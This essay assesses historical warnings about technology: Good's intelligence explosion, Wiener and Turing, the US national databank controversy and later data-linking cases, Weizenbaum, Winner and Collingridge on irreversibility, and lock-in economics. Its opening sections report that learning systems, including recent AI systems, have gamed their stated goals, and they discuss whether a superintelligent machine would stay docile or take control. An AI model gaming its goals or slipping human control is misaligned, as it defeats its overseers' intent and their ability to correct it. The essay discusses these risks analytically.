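The explosion does not follow just from machines designing better machines. If the first machine scores 100 on some scale of ability, its successor scores 150, and each later improvement is half the one before, every machine designs a better one but none ever reaches 200. Good's argument needs each improvement to make the next one at least about as easy, and that depends on how hard the remaining problems are, so his word "unquestionably" was too strong. People would still be left behind without an explosion, because his definition already puts the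 first machine far ahead of them.

Good's condition about docility matters most for control, but Gizmodo notes that people who quote the passage usually leave it out. Good found it curious that the point was so seldom made outside science fiction, in a remark quoted by flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. The condition seems circular, because if the machine is docile enough to explain honestly how to control it, people already have a good deal of control, and if it isn't, they can't trust the explanation. Good may have hoped to use a short period of docility to find a lasting method of control. People would still have to check advice from something much cleverer than they were. They would also face Wiener's problem of defining "serving human beings" so that a literal-minded machine could not satisfy the definition in some terrible way.

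Accounts of the paper also tend to leave out its opening sentence, in which Good recommended building the machine he warned about: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine."

### What people could test, and what has happened since

Wiener's prediction that learning machines would find strategies their makers did not foresee *held*, and was already true when he published it. By 1960, anyone with a large enough computer could test whether a program could learn to beat its author. Wiener's friends expected programs to reach master-level chess within 10 to 25 years, an estimate he declined to endorse. It took about 23 years. Programs have since beaten the world's best players at chess and Go, the games Turing suggested for teaching a machine. Turing's idea of teaching machines also *held* in outline, since engineers now train AI systems with examples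 and rewards instead of writing out their behaviour rule by rule.

That has made Samuel's position harder to defend. Engineers still write the procedure a system learns by, so in a sense everything it does follows from their instructions. But nobody writes the rules the trained system uses to pick its next word, and researchers can only partly work them out afterwards.

The claim about speed *held*, even for software that does not learn. In August 2012 faulty trading software cost the American broker Knight Capital about $440 million in roughly 45 minutes, before its staff could stop it. The claim about goals also *held*. Learning systems have repeatedly scored well on their stated goals by doing something nobody wanted, including in recent incidents with AI systems. Wiener's nuclear example is *undecided*. No government has announced that it lets a learning machine decide when to launch,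 but Wiener gave no date, and we would need evidence that governments held back because of warnings like his to say the danger was averted.

Turing's prediction that machines would outstrip people *held in part*, because machines now surpass most people at many intellectual tasks but do not yet surpass everyone at all of them. His prediction that machines would take control is *undecided*, with more than nine centuries left of the thousand years he allowed for it.

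Nobody could test Good's intelligence explosion in 1965, because no machine could design another version of itself, even a worse one. AI models now write much of the code for their successors. But people still direct that work, and progress has also come from more chips and more money, so we can't yet tell whether the improvements would speed up or fade if the machines worked alone. Both the explosion and the machine's docility remain *undecided*. Good's opening sentence said that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. If by "early" he meant within a few decades, that claim *failed*, because nobody built the machine and humanity survived.

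## The fear of national databanks, 1965 to the present

In April 1965, a committee of American economists asked their government for a single office where researchers could find and use federal statistics. By the summer of 1966, newspapers were comparing the plan to an octopus and to Big Brother, the dictator in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Critics called this kind of central computer file, with records on individuals, a databank. Like Wiener in 1950, they feared the people who would use the computer, and hardly anyone in the dispute expected the machine itself to get out of control.

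### A plan for better statistics

As Kraus (2013) recounts in *Statistical Dèjá Vu*, twenty federal agencies held over 600 major data sets on about 100 million punchcards and 30,000 computer tapes, and economists and other researchers often could not find out what existed. The committee, led by the Yale economist Richard Ruggles, proposed a National Data Center that would obtain tapes from the agencies, preserve them and supply results to scholars for a fee. Yorsz (1976), in *A Study of the Movement for A National Statistical Data Center (1960-1967)*, compares the center's intended role to that of the Library of Congress.

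The Bureau of the Budget then hired a consultant, Edgar Dunn, to review the idea. Dunn thought the main problem was that agencies organised their files in incompatible ways, so nobody could link their records. He saw little need to move most of the tapes into one building once the formats matched. According to Yorsz, people overlooked this difference from Ruggles, partly because Dunn also listed 9,000 tapes that might form the core of a centre.

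Connecting records is useful for research, but it also explains why people feared databanks. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a training scheme raises wages. She needs a list of trainees from one agency and their incomes from another, matched person by person. She will publish only averages, but someone must first build a file listing each trainee's income, and an official with access to that file could look up one person's income as easily as she can calculate the average.

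Ruggles and Dunn wrote little about privacy. The Census Bureau had a good record of keeping people's answers confidential, and the planners assumed that a data centre would follow the same rules. Dunn later called the omission "a gigantic oversight".

### How Congress stopped it

Dunn testified before a Senate subcommittee in June 1966, and a House subcommittee under Cornelius Gallagher, a Democrat from New Jersey, took up the plan in July. Gallagher accepted that nobody intended to compile dossiers, but he worried about what "an innocent statistical center could turn into as the years roll by". The dangers he listed included errors in the data and misuse by staff or people with remote access. The writer Vance Packard told the subcommittee that an American Big Brother might turn out to be "a relentless bureaucrat obsessed with efficiency". Dunn wrote to the budget office that he did not have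 "the foggiest idea" what had started the controversy.

He argued that a statistical system reports totals, while an intelligence system reports on individuals. That fairly describes their purposes, but the same linked file can serve both, and only rules about who may ask what separate the two uses. In 1967 the budget office offered a stronger safeguard, agreeing that the centre would hold only summaries and samples. If the centre held records on one person in a thousand, as a census sample from the 1960s did, an official looking for a particular citizen would almost always find nothing.

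This did not save the plan. In August 1968 Gallagher's subcommittee advised the government to postpone the centre until it had fully explored how to protect privacy. By 1970 the discussion was over, as Holt writes in *60 Years Ago, Congress Warned Us About the Surveillance State. What Happened?*

### What Miller, Baran and Westin predicted

In 1967, the law professor Arthur Miller wrote in *The Atlantic* that a central computer might become "the heart of a government surveillance system". His two reasons were its "insatiable appetite for information" and its inability to forget anything. The first is really about officials, who tend to find new uses for a file once they have it. The second was too strong, because a computer's owners can delete its records. American law now requires credit bureaus to remove most unpaid debts from their reports after seven years.

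Paul Baran, an engineer whose work on networks helped lead to the internet, told Gallagher's subcommittee that many large computers, "if interconnected", could endanger the right to privacy "as we know it today", even without a central computer. If he was right, stopping the National Data Center would not be enough to protect privacy. Gallagher came to share this view. In 1968 he compared the scattered files of hospitals, police departments and credit bureaus to early railways, which took years to join up into a national network.

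Alan Westin of Columbia University, who wrote *Privacy and Freedom* (1967), made the most specific predictions. In a 1968 article for *Playboy*, he followed an imaginary commuter, Roger M. Smith, through a day in 1975. Gizmodo's *In Dystopian 1975, The Government's "Snooping Machine" Watches Us All* quotes the main details, which readers can check separately.

| Westin's scenario | By 1975 | By 2026 |
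|---|---|---|
| A camera at the toll gate reads Smith's number plate and checks it against police lists | Failed. Police had a national computer list of stolen cars, but an officer had to read the plate | Came true. Plate-reading cameras are common on American roads |
| Smith identifies himself all day by thumbprint, voice and national ID number | Failed | Partly true. Many people approve payments with a fingerprint or face, but the Social Security number is only a makeshift national ID |
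| Cash disappears except for pocket change | Failed. Shoppers mostly used cash and cheques | Partly true. Cards and phones handle most payments, but cash survives |
| Every significant movement and purchase goes into a permanent central record | Failed | Partly true. Phone companies, banks and apps record much of it, in many separate collections |
| Four master files cover each person's education, employment, finances and citizenship | Failed, though credit bureaus already had financial files on much of the population | Partly true. Most of the information exists, but not as four files |
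| One reel of laser-written tape can hold 20 typed pages on every American | Failed as a practical matter. Computer centres still used magnetic tape | Came true in another form. That is about 6 terabytes, which fits on one hard drive |

Westin may have meant this more as a warning than as a forecast, but he chose the date, and the scenario had not come true by then. A study of 55 organisations that were advanced users of computers, which he and a colleague published in 1972, helps explain why. *Social and Political Dimensions of Privacy* (Westin, 2003) recalls their finding that computers had not yet changed privacy much, because storage and processing cost too much, the software was limited, and organisations guarded their files as competitive assets. The study also predicted that falling costs would remove some of these obstacles from the later 1970s on.

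### What the Privacy Act restricted

Congress passed the Privacy Act in 1974, after Watergate and the exposure of abuses by the FBI and CIA. The Act bars federal agencies from disclosing a person's record, even to another agency, without that person's written consent, unless an exception applies. Agencies must announce what systems of records they keep, protect them, and let people see and correct their own files.

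One large exception lets an agency share records for a "routine use", meaning a use compatible with the purpose for which it collected them. The agency itself writes the list of such uses. Congress also did not forbid agencies to compare their files by computer. In 1988 it added procedures for doing so, such as written agreements between the agencies.

Holt quotes the historian Margaret O'Mara, who objects that the lawmakers of this period never asked whether the government should have gathered the information at all. Her objection is slightly unfair to the Act, which allows agencies to keep only what is relevant and necessary to their lawful purposes, but in practice the agency is the first to judge what is necessary.

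The Act also did not regulate most private companies. Congress had regulated credit bureaus in 1970, when the bureaus had files on 110 million consumers, but a commission that studied the rest of the private sector advised in 1977 against a single federal privacy law. Data brokers, companies that trade in personal data, expanded under few federal limits. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission reported that one of them had 3,000 categories of data covering nearly every American consumer. Intelligence agencies also buy such data, so the government can sometimes obtain records that it may not collect directly.

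In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, including who called whom and for how long. Phone companies had created these records largely to run their networks and bill customers. Critics in the 1960s had feared that files made for one purpose would be used for another, and here their prediction clearly held. But the practice was reversible. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, and the records stayed with the phone companies.

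### Joining up the federal files in 2025 and 2026

On 20 March 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to eliminate "information silos" in order to find waste and fraud. Agencies were to give designated officials access to all unclassified records and remove internal rules that hindered sharing. The economists of 1965 had wanted linked data for research on groups, whereas Trump's order gave access to officials, who can act on what they find about a particular person.

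The Department of Agriculture relied on the order when it demanded that states hand over records on people who receive food aid. A group of states sued, and in October 2025 a federal judge in California temporarily stopped the department from enforcing the demand against them. The two largest disputes arise from other actions. One concerns an order on elections that Trump signed five days after this one, and the other concerns access that began in January 2025.

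The elections case is about SAVE, a system that the Department of Homeland Security runs to check immigration status. The D.C. Circuit's *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026) describes how it changed. For nearly forty years, officials mainly used it to look up one immigrant at a time in the department's own records. Since 2025, states have been able to submit long lists of voters with their birth dates and Social Security numbers. Homeland Security passes each list to the Social Security Administration, which compares it with its files and reports whether each detail matches and whether the person is a citizen, foreign-born or dead. Homeland Security then shows results to the state. If the state supplied only part of a Social Security number and the Social Security Administration finds a match, Homeland Security receives the full number for its own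 records.

Two agencies did this without building a national data centre, by connecting files they already had, much as Baran described. Swenson and Hussein (2026), in *Judge blocks use of federal database to check citizenship*, report that at least 25 states used the new version and that it scanned at least 67 million voter registrations. They also report an error of the sort Gallagher had feared: Texas temporarily cancelled the registration of Anthony Nel, a citizen for more than a decade, after a check wrongly flagged him as a possible noncitizen.

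The courts have gone back and forth:

- On 22 June 2026 a district judge ruled the new system unlawful. She found that the agencies had knowingly violated legal protections against centralising such data.
- On 4 September the appeals court refused, by two votes to one, to let the government keep using it during the appeal, partly because the government had raised its main arguments too late. A judge in Florida had meanwhile ordered the government to restore the new features for four states, according to Martinez (2026), in *Federal Appeals Court Declines to Revive DHS's Overhauled Voter Database*.
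- On 25 September the Supreme Court allowed the government to use the system again, as NPR reported in *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026).

The other dispute is about the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team led at first by Elon Musk. The government's personnel office gave DOGE staff access to databases covering tens of millions of federal employees, retirees and job applicants. On 20 October 2026 a judge in New York ruled that the office had broken the Privacy Act by disclosing the records and failing to protect them. Trujillo (2026), in *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful*, writes that the office has since withdrawn the access and that the judge will decide on a remedy later. The plaintiffs still want the court to have any remaining copies deleted, according to Federal News Network's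 *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules* (2026). That will be harder than withdrawing access, because it is difficult to prove that nobody has kept a copy.

### Did the warning work?

The warning may have averted the danger for decades. The budget office retreated and Congress then restricted disclosure, which is good evidence that people acted on it. Westin also describes a consensus that governments should not merge citizens' records from separate agencies. It was never written into law, but he thought it governed such projects through the 1980s. Denmark, a rough comparison, set up a central population register in 1968 and gave every resident a number that public authorities share. Without the hearings, the United States might have done something similar, although Denmark is far smaller and its citizens trust their government more.

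The warning was only partly responsible, however. Westin's own study shows that cost and rivalry were holding back linked files in the early 1970s anyway. The Privacy Act probably mattered more later, when linking became cheap, and plaintiffs sued under it in 2025.

The other reading is that Congress blocked the national data centre while the same linking of records grew elsewhere. A Senate survey begun in 1966 found more than three billion records on individuals already in federal files. Stopping the centre did nothing about those records, which were more dangerous than the centre's collection of samples would have been because officials used them to make decisions about named people. Holt goes further and calls the centre's defeat a "pyrrhic victory" that left Americans' data to private companies. This seems to me to treat two decisions as one, because cancelling a statistical office gave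 no company any data. Leaving most companies out of the Privacy Act was a separate choice, and it helped data brokers far more.

The second reading fits the evidence better. Baran's prediction *held*, because connected computers now expose far more of people's lives than any file did in 1966. Miller's *held in part*, because governments built surveillance systems on stored records, but without the central computer he predicted. The single federal dossier on every citizen was *averted* for several decades, partly because of high costs. Whether the government will now assemble one by connecting its files is *undecided* and depends partly on open court cases.

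## Weizenbaum, Winner and Collingridge on technology that cannot be withdrawn, 1954 to 1980

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul claimed in *La technique* (1954), published in English in 1964 as *The Technological Society*, that technique grows by its own logic and that people no longer direct it. By "technique" he meant every method people have rationally worked out for efficiency, including office routines as well as machines. He therefore denied that a government could examine a technology and turn it down, as the congressmen who later stopped the National Data Center assumed it could.

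Winner, who drew heavily on Ellul in *Autonomous Technology*, sets out the reasoning. Methods depend on one another, so people who adopt one soon have to adopt others. They still talk about aims such as happiness or justice, but they treat the meaning of these words as settled and concentrate on finding the best means. If they also agree to judge means by efficiency and can measure it, the measurement determines which means they choose. Ellul thought that a person who picks the most efficient method isn't really choosing, because "a machine could effect the same operation".

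Efficiency can decide which technique people choose only if they agree on what to count. An airliner that crosses the Atlantic in half the time is more efficient if passengers' hours matter most, and less efficient if fuel and noise do. In 1971 the US Congress stopped paying for a supersonic airliner after years of argument about its cost and noise. Ellul could reply that the airliner was the less efficient technique, but then anything people chose would count as efficient and no event could prove him wrong. If he meant that people never refuse an available technique, he was wrong. His point that methods depend on one another is much stronger, and it applies well to computers.

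### Weizenbaum's three claims

Joseph Weizenbaum had seen an institution come to depend on a computer. From 1955 he worked at General Electric on a system that processed cheques for the Bank of America, according to *The Limits of Computation*. In the 1960s, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by matching keywords and turning users' statements into questions. Users confided in it as if it were a person, which disturbed him. He published *Computer Power and Human Reason* in 1976.

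Rough Type's *Eliza's world* quotes the passage of the book that deals most directly with giving up computers. It contains three claims:

1. A computer is indispensable once it is so thoroughly built into a structure that removing it would fatally damage the whole.
2. Introducing computers into some complex activities may therefore be "an irreversible commitment".
3. Society did not need computers to survive after the Second World War. It came to need them because American government and business embraced them uncritically and took on a form that depended on them.

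Weizenbaum rightly called the first claim "virtually a tautology", since a structure that would be wrecked by removing a computer needs that computer by definition. The claim doesn't help anyone tell which computers are indispensable. The payroll director's computer was not indispensable in its first year, but it nearly was after twenty.

The second claim is weak because it is qualified by "may". A computer also becomes embedded after it is bought, so somebody could interrupt the process. The claim is still a useful warning to buyers, because a director who compares the price of the computer with the clerks' wages in the first year has no reason to include the cost of reversing her decision two decades later.

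The third claim is about history, so evidence can count against it. In 1950 American banks, airlines and tax collectors worked with clerks, typewriters and punched-card machines, so the country could survive without electronic computers then. It is harder to tell whether it could have kept growing without them. Cheques are a good test of this. *The Limits of Computation* reports that Americans wrote four billion cheques in 1943 and eight billion in 1952, and that bankers expected 14 billion by 1960.

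Cheque volume was growing before the banks had computers, so they did not invent the problem to justify buying machines. But they had just handled one doubling by hand, and the forecast growth to 1960 was less than another doubling. They could have hired more clerks or charged more for each cheque. They could also have copied the European giro system, in which payers send instructions straight to the office that holds their account, so no cheque has to travel back. By the mid-1990s Americans were writing roughly 50 billion cheques a year, too many for clerks to realistically have taken over. As Weizenbaum's account implies, much of the volume that made computers essential to banks built up after banks had adopted them.

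In the book, Weizenbaum made a similar argument about welfare. He suggested that neighbourhoods might have run it using human judgment, but that computers let officials keep a centralised system going, which removed the pressure to change it. This is harder to test, because without computers officials might have let the queues grow rather than change the system.

In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, Weizenbaum (1972) wrote that computers had affected society much less than the newspapers suggested. He dismissed airline reservation systems and computerised hospitals as services for a small and mostly affluent minority. If that was true in 1972, it is hard to see how computers had "quickly" become essential to society's survival by 1976. The third claim *held in part*. Banks that had managed without computers came to depend on them, but nobody can show how well the alternatives would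 have worked.

### McCarthy's attack

John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name and led the AI laboratory at Stanford, attacked Weizenbaum's book in a review titled "An Unreasonable Book". In an early draft, McCarthy (1976) wrote that Weizenbaum was using computing to support Ellul and the critics Lewis Mumford and Theodore Roszak, who held that the scientific view of the world was morally wrong. He complained that Weizenbaum made extreme statements and later contradicted them. He thought the book, taken literally, would rule out medicine and experimental biology.

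McCarthy found five main points in the book: that computers cannot reason as powerfully as people, that there are tasks they should not do, that science has given people a wrong view of life, that science is not the main source of knowledge, and that certain people and institutions are bad. Weizenbaum (1976) answered these in turn in *A Response to John McCarthy*. None of the five concerned whether society could still do without computers, so the best-known attack on the book largely omitted its argument about irreversibility.

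Weizenbaum accepted only the second point as his. He had written that he saw no way to put a limit on a computer's intelligence, though he thought it would always be alien to human intelligence in some matters. He also denied that he idealised primitive life. He wrote that there had never been a time before technology and that "history cannot be reversed", so he was not asking anyone to remove computers, but he thought people could look for ways to reduce the harm their commitment to technology did them.

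In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) admitted that he had misstated the role of science, since people know many ordinary facts without it. He still considered inconsistency a major fault of Weizenbaum's book. Sarasin (2022), rereading the book more than forty years after its German edition, also found it sweeping and contradictory. The shift between 1972 and 1976 suggests that their criticism has some merit.

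McCarthy's more interesting worry was that supporters of "technology assessment", who wanted someone to study the effects of new technologies in advance, were trying to gain "power of approval over scientific work", and that Weizenbaum was helping them. Weizenbaum had appealed to each scientist's own conscience. But if conscience is not enough to stop a harmful project, somebody else needs the authority to stop it, and McCarthy was right to ask who that would be.

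The computer scientist Bruce Buchanan wrote a milder review. Weizenbaum had asked researchers to renounce projects with "irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects". Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, objected that almost any interesting research on energy, communication or transport would have side effects that nobody could foresee. This is a good objection to a rule against unforeseeable effects, but Weizenbaum's rule also required the effects to be irreversible, so it would stop far fewer projects.

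### Programs nobody understands

In the 1972 article Weizenbaum gave another reason why people might be stuck with their computers. They cannot safely change a program they do not understand. He contrasted Dendral, a chemistry program that Buchanan had helped to write, with the military programs that selected targets in Vietnam or ran war games at the Pentagon. Dendral rested on explicit chemical theory, so a chemist who doubted a result could challenge the theory. The military programs were "enormous patchworks" of programming tricks. Teams had put them together over many years, and most of the original programmers had left by the time anyone used them.

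Weizenbaum expected that people would make decisions by rules nobody could state, and that the rules would become "immune to change", because any substantial alteration would probably stop the program from working. He thought some operating systems, the basic software of large computers, had already reached this point. Nobody liked them, but they could not be abolished because too many people depended on them. He feared that such systems would pass from one generation to the next and only grow.

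Weizenbaum's claim that large programs would exceed any one person's understanding *held*, and it was probably already true when he made it. His claim that nobody could substantially change them *failed*. IBM, for example, introduced a mainframe operating system in the 1960s and has been rebuilding it since, in steps small enough that customers could keep working. Many customers still depend on its descendants, so Weizenbaum was more accurate about dependence than about change.

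Rosenberg (1980) studied the problem at more length in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, a master's thesis that Weizenbaum supervised and an IBM research contract helped to fund. Rosenberg argued that whether a system is incomprehensible depends on who is trying to understand it and for what purpose. An airline reservation system may be clear to the clerk who uses it every day but baffling to the analyst who has to modify it.

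Rosenberg didn't think bad code was the main cause, because the designers often had no clear theory of the problem or had simplified it to suit a computer. Better programming could not fix that, since a well-written program can still solve the wrong problem.

She also connected incomprehensibility with trust. If people can't follow how a computer reached its answer, they have to do the work themselves or accept the answer uncritically, and she thought reliance then becomes "unjustified trust". This is slightly too strong, because people can check results without understanding the process. A payroll clerk who works out twenty payslips by hand each month learns a good deal about whether the computer is reliable, but much less about what it will do when the tax rules change, and Rosenberg's worry applies fully there. Buchanan suggested that programs should show their line of reasoning, and that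 managers should keep both the ability and the willingness to override them.

### Control without a machine's will

Langdon Winner, who thanked Weizenbaum for comments on his manuscript, wanted to explain how technology could be out of control even though machines have no desires. He began with what he called the technological imperative, which is that a technology works only if people rearrange its surroundings to suit it. Cars need fuel, repair shops and highways, so people who choose cars must also provide what Winner called the "means to the means". Some of these needs are entirely new, as when surgeons learned to transplant human hearts and created a shortage of them.

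A technology's needs become obligations when people rely on it for necessities. In a country that runs on electricity, someone who opposes the next power station can look foolish or malicious. Winner compared having a technology to having a child, because one decision commits people to many later ones they may not have foreseen.

The comparison is good, but it makes the later decisions look more fixed than they are. Electricity requires power stations, but the number depends on how much electricity people use, which depends partly on the price. After the 1973 oil crisis, American demand grew far more slowly than the power companies had forecast, and they cancelled dozens of planned nuclear reactors that they had said the country needed.

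The second part of Winner's explanation was reverse adaptation, in which people adjust their ends to fit the means they have. He gave the example of American college entrance tests, which were supposed to measure education, although schools were changing education to suit them. Because computers scored the tests from pencil marks, the tests could not measure writing, and an official of the testing organisation reported that teachers would stop requiring writing if the tests did not include it.

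Winner thought the same thing happened in large industries. A company that has invested heavily in a complex system needs predictable suppliers and customers, so it plans further ahead and tries to control them. If its original purpose eventually gets in the way of its growth, the company changes the purpose.

In 1969 the historian Thomas Hughes had described a similar case in the German chemical industry. Engineers there had learned to use hydrogen at high pressure, first to make ammonia and then methanol. They wanted another use for their expensive equipment and skilled staff, and chose to make petrol from coal. The petrol cost too much to compete on the open market, and in 1933 their company, IG Farben, made an agreement with the Nazi government that guaranteed its price. Hughes called this technological momentum. In later work he argued that people can shape a young system fairly easily,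 but that an old one is harder to change because it has trained staff, invested capital and organisations with an interest in keeping it. He thought a large enough shock could still change its direction. Hughes improves on Ellul by identifying the people who keep a technology going and explaining what they gain.

Winner sometimes overlooked the managers who, on Melman's account, made these decisions. He wrote that a system "may decide to take direct action" to control its own ends, though elsewhere he warned readers about language that treats objects as alive.

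Winner argued that in very complex organisations it can be hard to find out who is responsible, a problem he called loss of agency. In the late 1960s a presidential panel studying the US Defense Department often could not discover where important decisions had been made. When the army tried Lieutenant William Calley for the massacre of civilians at My Lai in Vietnam, his defence presented him as an insignificant part of a vast mechanism, while his superiors excused themselves by saying they had not known what was happening in the field. Winner expected automated warfare to make the problem worse, because a ground sensor cannot distinguish a truck full of weapons from a school bus, and the operator who acts on its signal may be hundreds of miles away.

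Weizenbaum had written in 1972 that responsibility for computer decisions had "altogether evaporated". That was an exaggeration, because courts can still hold individuals responsible. The military court convicted Calley, and in 1961 an Israeli court had convicted Adolf Eichmann, who organised the transport of Jews to the Nazi death camps, even though his defence called him a "small cog". But Calley was the only soldier convicted for My Lai, which supports Winner's view that complex organisations protect the people further from the act.

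At the end of the book, Winner proposed "Luddism as epistemology", in which groups of people would agree to stop using a chosen technology for a while to learn what depended on it. This is the book's best practical suggestion, because people would test whether they could live without something instead of arguing about it. The payroll director would be running such an experiment by processing pay by hand for one month each year.

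### Collingridge's dilemma of control

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British technology scholar David Collingridge presented these worries as a problem for people who make decisions about technology. As Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know about them and can change the technology. In the early years they can change it but don't know enough about the harm to justify doing so. Later they know about the harm, but control has become "costly and slow". In 1908, for example, engineers and governments could easily have changed the car, but nobody could predict what it would do to air quality and social life. By the time the effects were obvious, changing cars had become very difficult.

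Collingridge attributed this inflexibility mainly to technologies growing dependent on one another, so that changing one means changing many. He also blamed competition, because whoever gives up a technology first may lose to those who keep it. Long construction times contribute too, because builders spend most of the money before they learn of their mistakes. Planners can add to the problem through what he called the hedging circle. For example, they build extra power stations in case demand grows, the plentiful supply encourages people to use more electricity, and the growth seems to prove the planners right. Economists later developed formal models of lock-in, in which a technology becomes hard to replace once it is established.

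Leaded petrol only partly fits Collingridge's dilemma. American companies began selling it in 1923 to stop engines from knocking. Refineries and car makers then adapted to it, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped only in 2021. Withdrawing it was slow and costly, but possible. However, people had a serious warning while it was still easy to withdraw, so the early ignorance that Collingridge assumed was only partial. In 1925 public health experts told an official conference in Washington that lead from exhausts might poison the public. They did not persuade those with the power to act, and the companies resumed sales in 1926 after a short suspension.

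Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. In ordinary decisions under risk, people can list the possible outcomes and estimate how likely each is, but they cannot even list all the outcomes of a new technology. He therefore advised choosing technologies that stay correctable, so that people can discover a mistake quickly and repair it cheaply. He considered this equivalent to choosing systems that are easy to control and keeping future options open, and he admitted that it usually costs more.

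Croy's main criticism is that nobody can decide how much to spend on this without the forecasts that Collingridge rejected. In the payroll example, suppose that running one month's pay by hand each year costs £10,000, or £200,000 over twenty years, and reduces the cost of returning to paper from £4 million to £100,000. If a disaster left everyone without wages for three months, the director would pay up to £1 million to return, so the annual exercise would have gained her £900,000. With no other benefit, the exercise is worth the money only if the chance of such a disaster over the twenty years is more than about 22 per cent, and she has no good way to estimate that chance in the first year.

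Croy adds that some mistakes are trivial, and that people searching for a cure for AIDS may reasonably accept less flexibility in exchange for speed. He also thinks the dilemma exaggerates the difference between early ignorance and late knowledge. People in 1990 could foresee much more about electric cars, though not everything, than people in 1908 could about petrol cars. He recommends developing several alternatives at once while knowledge is scarce, and making sure some are easy to correct.

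This is sensible, but Collingridge's advice still has some use. The director can see that trained clerks would help with most faults without predicting which one will stop the computer. Some precautions, such as keeping the old ledgers in the basement, are also so cheap that a rough guess is enough to justify them.

In 2018 Audley Genus and Andy Stirling argued that Collingridge was still relevant to the debate about responsible innovation, but that his approach needed more public participation and accountability. Participation and accountability matter because the people who pay to keep a technology correctable are often not the people who suffer when it fails. The director would have to find the £10,000 every year, but a failure would leave her 3,000 employees without wages.

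## Economic evidence on technological lock-in since 1985

Collingridge's dilemma of control depends on established technologies being hard to change, but he had no way to calculate how hard. In the 1980s economists began to model the problem and look for real cases. The argument started with the QWERTY typewriter keyboard.

David (1985) described in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* how the QWERTY keyboard layout outlived the reason for it. Around 1870 the American inventor Christopher Sholes repeatedly rearranged the keys of his typewriter to stop its metal typebars from jamming. By the 1890s rival machines had solved the jamming problem in other ways, and some had a keyboard with the most useful letters in the middle row. Manufacturers settled on QWERTY anyway. David called this path dependence, meaning that an outcome depends on the order of past events as well as present conditions.

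David thought three conditions had produced this result. First, the parts of the system were interrelated, since a typewriter was of little use to an office without typists who knew its keyboard. Second, there were increasing returns to adoption, because typists had more reason to learn QWERTY as more offices bought QWERTY machines, and offices had more reason to buy those machines as more typists learned the layout. Third, the investment was hard to undo, because retraining a typist was expensive. Manufacturers could by then change the keys at little cost, so they adapted their machines to the typists.

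The payroll computer meets all three conditions. It has to produce files in the format the bank reads, the format is useful because every employer uses it, and the clerks took their skills with them when they retired.

### Arthur's model

The economist Brian Arthur modeled this kind of story mathematically in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). His model has two new technologies, A and B, that nobody owns. People arrive one at a time in random order, choose one technology and keep it. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. The version he published in 1989 became the standard model of lock-in.

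Puffert, an economic historian, illustrates the model with numbers in an encyclopedia article on path dependence. A newcomer gets 10 points from the technology she prefers and 8 from the other, plus 0.1 for every earlier adopter of the one she chooses. If 30 people have chosen A and 20 have chosen B, a newcomer who prefers B would get 12 points from B and 11 from A, so she chooses B. If 50 people have chosen A instead of 30, she would get 13 points from A and still 12 from B, so she chooses A despite preferring B.

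She switches once A leads by more than 20. From then on everyone chooses A, so its lead can only grow. This is lock-in, a state in which each new adopter chooses the leading technology even if they would have preferred another at the start.

Until the market locks in, A's lead rises or falls by one with each arrival, like the winnings of a gambler betting on coin tosses. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* uses this comparison to work out the odds. If a newcomer who would do equally well with either technology follows her own preference, the market locks in when one side leads by 21, which takes an average of 21 × 21 = 441 arrivals from an even start. A wins if its lead reaches 21 and loses if it falls to −21. Its chance of winning is its distance from −21 divided by the distance between the two limits, so a lead of 10 gives it a chance of (10 + 21)/(21 + 21)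 = 31/42, or about 74 per cent. A lead of 10 could easily come from a few early customers who happened to like A.

Without increasing returns, early chance events would not matter much. Everyone would follow their own preference regardless of how many people had already adopted each technology, and each technology would end up with about half the market.

Once A has locked in, a small subsidy for B doesn't change anyone's choice. The subsidy has to cover the whole gap between the two technologies, which grows by 0.1 with every new adopter of A. The last column below shows the expected cost of paying each newcomer just enough to choose B until B leads by 21, assuming the government knows which technology each newcomer prefers.

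| A's lead | Payment to a newcomer who prefers B | Payment to a newcomer who prefers A | Expected total cost of reversing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.1 | 4.1 | about 43 |
| 50 | 3 | 7 | about 148 |
| 100 | 8 | 12 | about 525 |

Doubling the lead from 50 to 100 makes the reversal about three and a half times as expensive, because the government has to pay more people and pay each of them more. This illustrates Collingridge's complaint about late control. Arthur also warned that a government could overcorrect. If it wants road and rail to share the freight market, a small subsidy might do nothing and a large one might drive out the side that was winning.

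### How a worse technology could win

In the first version of the model, neither technology is better for everyone, so lock-in disappoints some people without making the whole group worse off. Arthur used a second version, which Puffert also describes, to show that a whole market could choose badly. In this version, everyone has the same preferences. Technology A gives 10 points plus 0.1 for each earlier adopter of A, while B gives 4 points plus 0.3 for each earlier adopter of B.

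The first person chooses A because it gives 10 points and B gives only 4. This makes A slightly better for the second person, who also chooses it, and nobody tries B. The first 100 people receive 1,495 points in total, but they would have received 1,885 if they had all chosen B. Each of them still chose sensibly, because the first person to pick B would have lost 6 points and only other people would have benefited.

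The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that real markets have people whose job is to prevent this. If a company owned B, it could sell B below cost at first and raise the price later. On these numbers, it would have to pay the first customer 6 points, the second 5.7 and the twentieth 0.3, for a total of 63. After that, B would be at least as good as the unused A without any payment. The hundredth customer would get 33.7 points from B and only 10 from A, so the company could charge her more than 20 points and she would still buy. Farrell and Klemperer note in *Co-ordination and Lock-in* that firms do compete this way, using introductory offers and price wars to win customers they expect to keep.

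Liebowitz and Margolis also distinguished three degrees of path dependence, according to what it costs people:

1. In the first degree, history decides the outcome, but no other outcome would have been better.
2. In the second, another outcome would have been better, but people could not have known this in time, or changing course would cost more than it is worth.
3. In the third, people could have had a better outcome for less than it was worth to them, and still did not get it.

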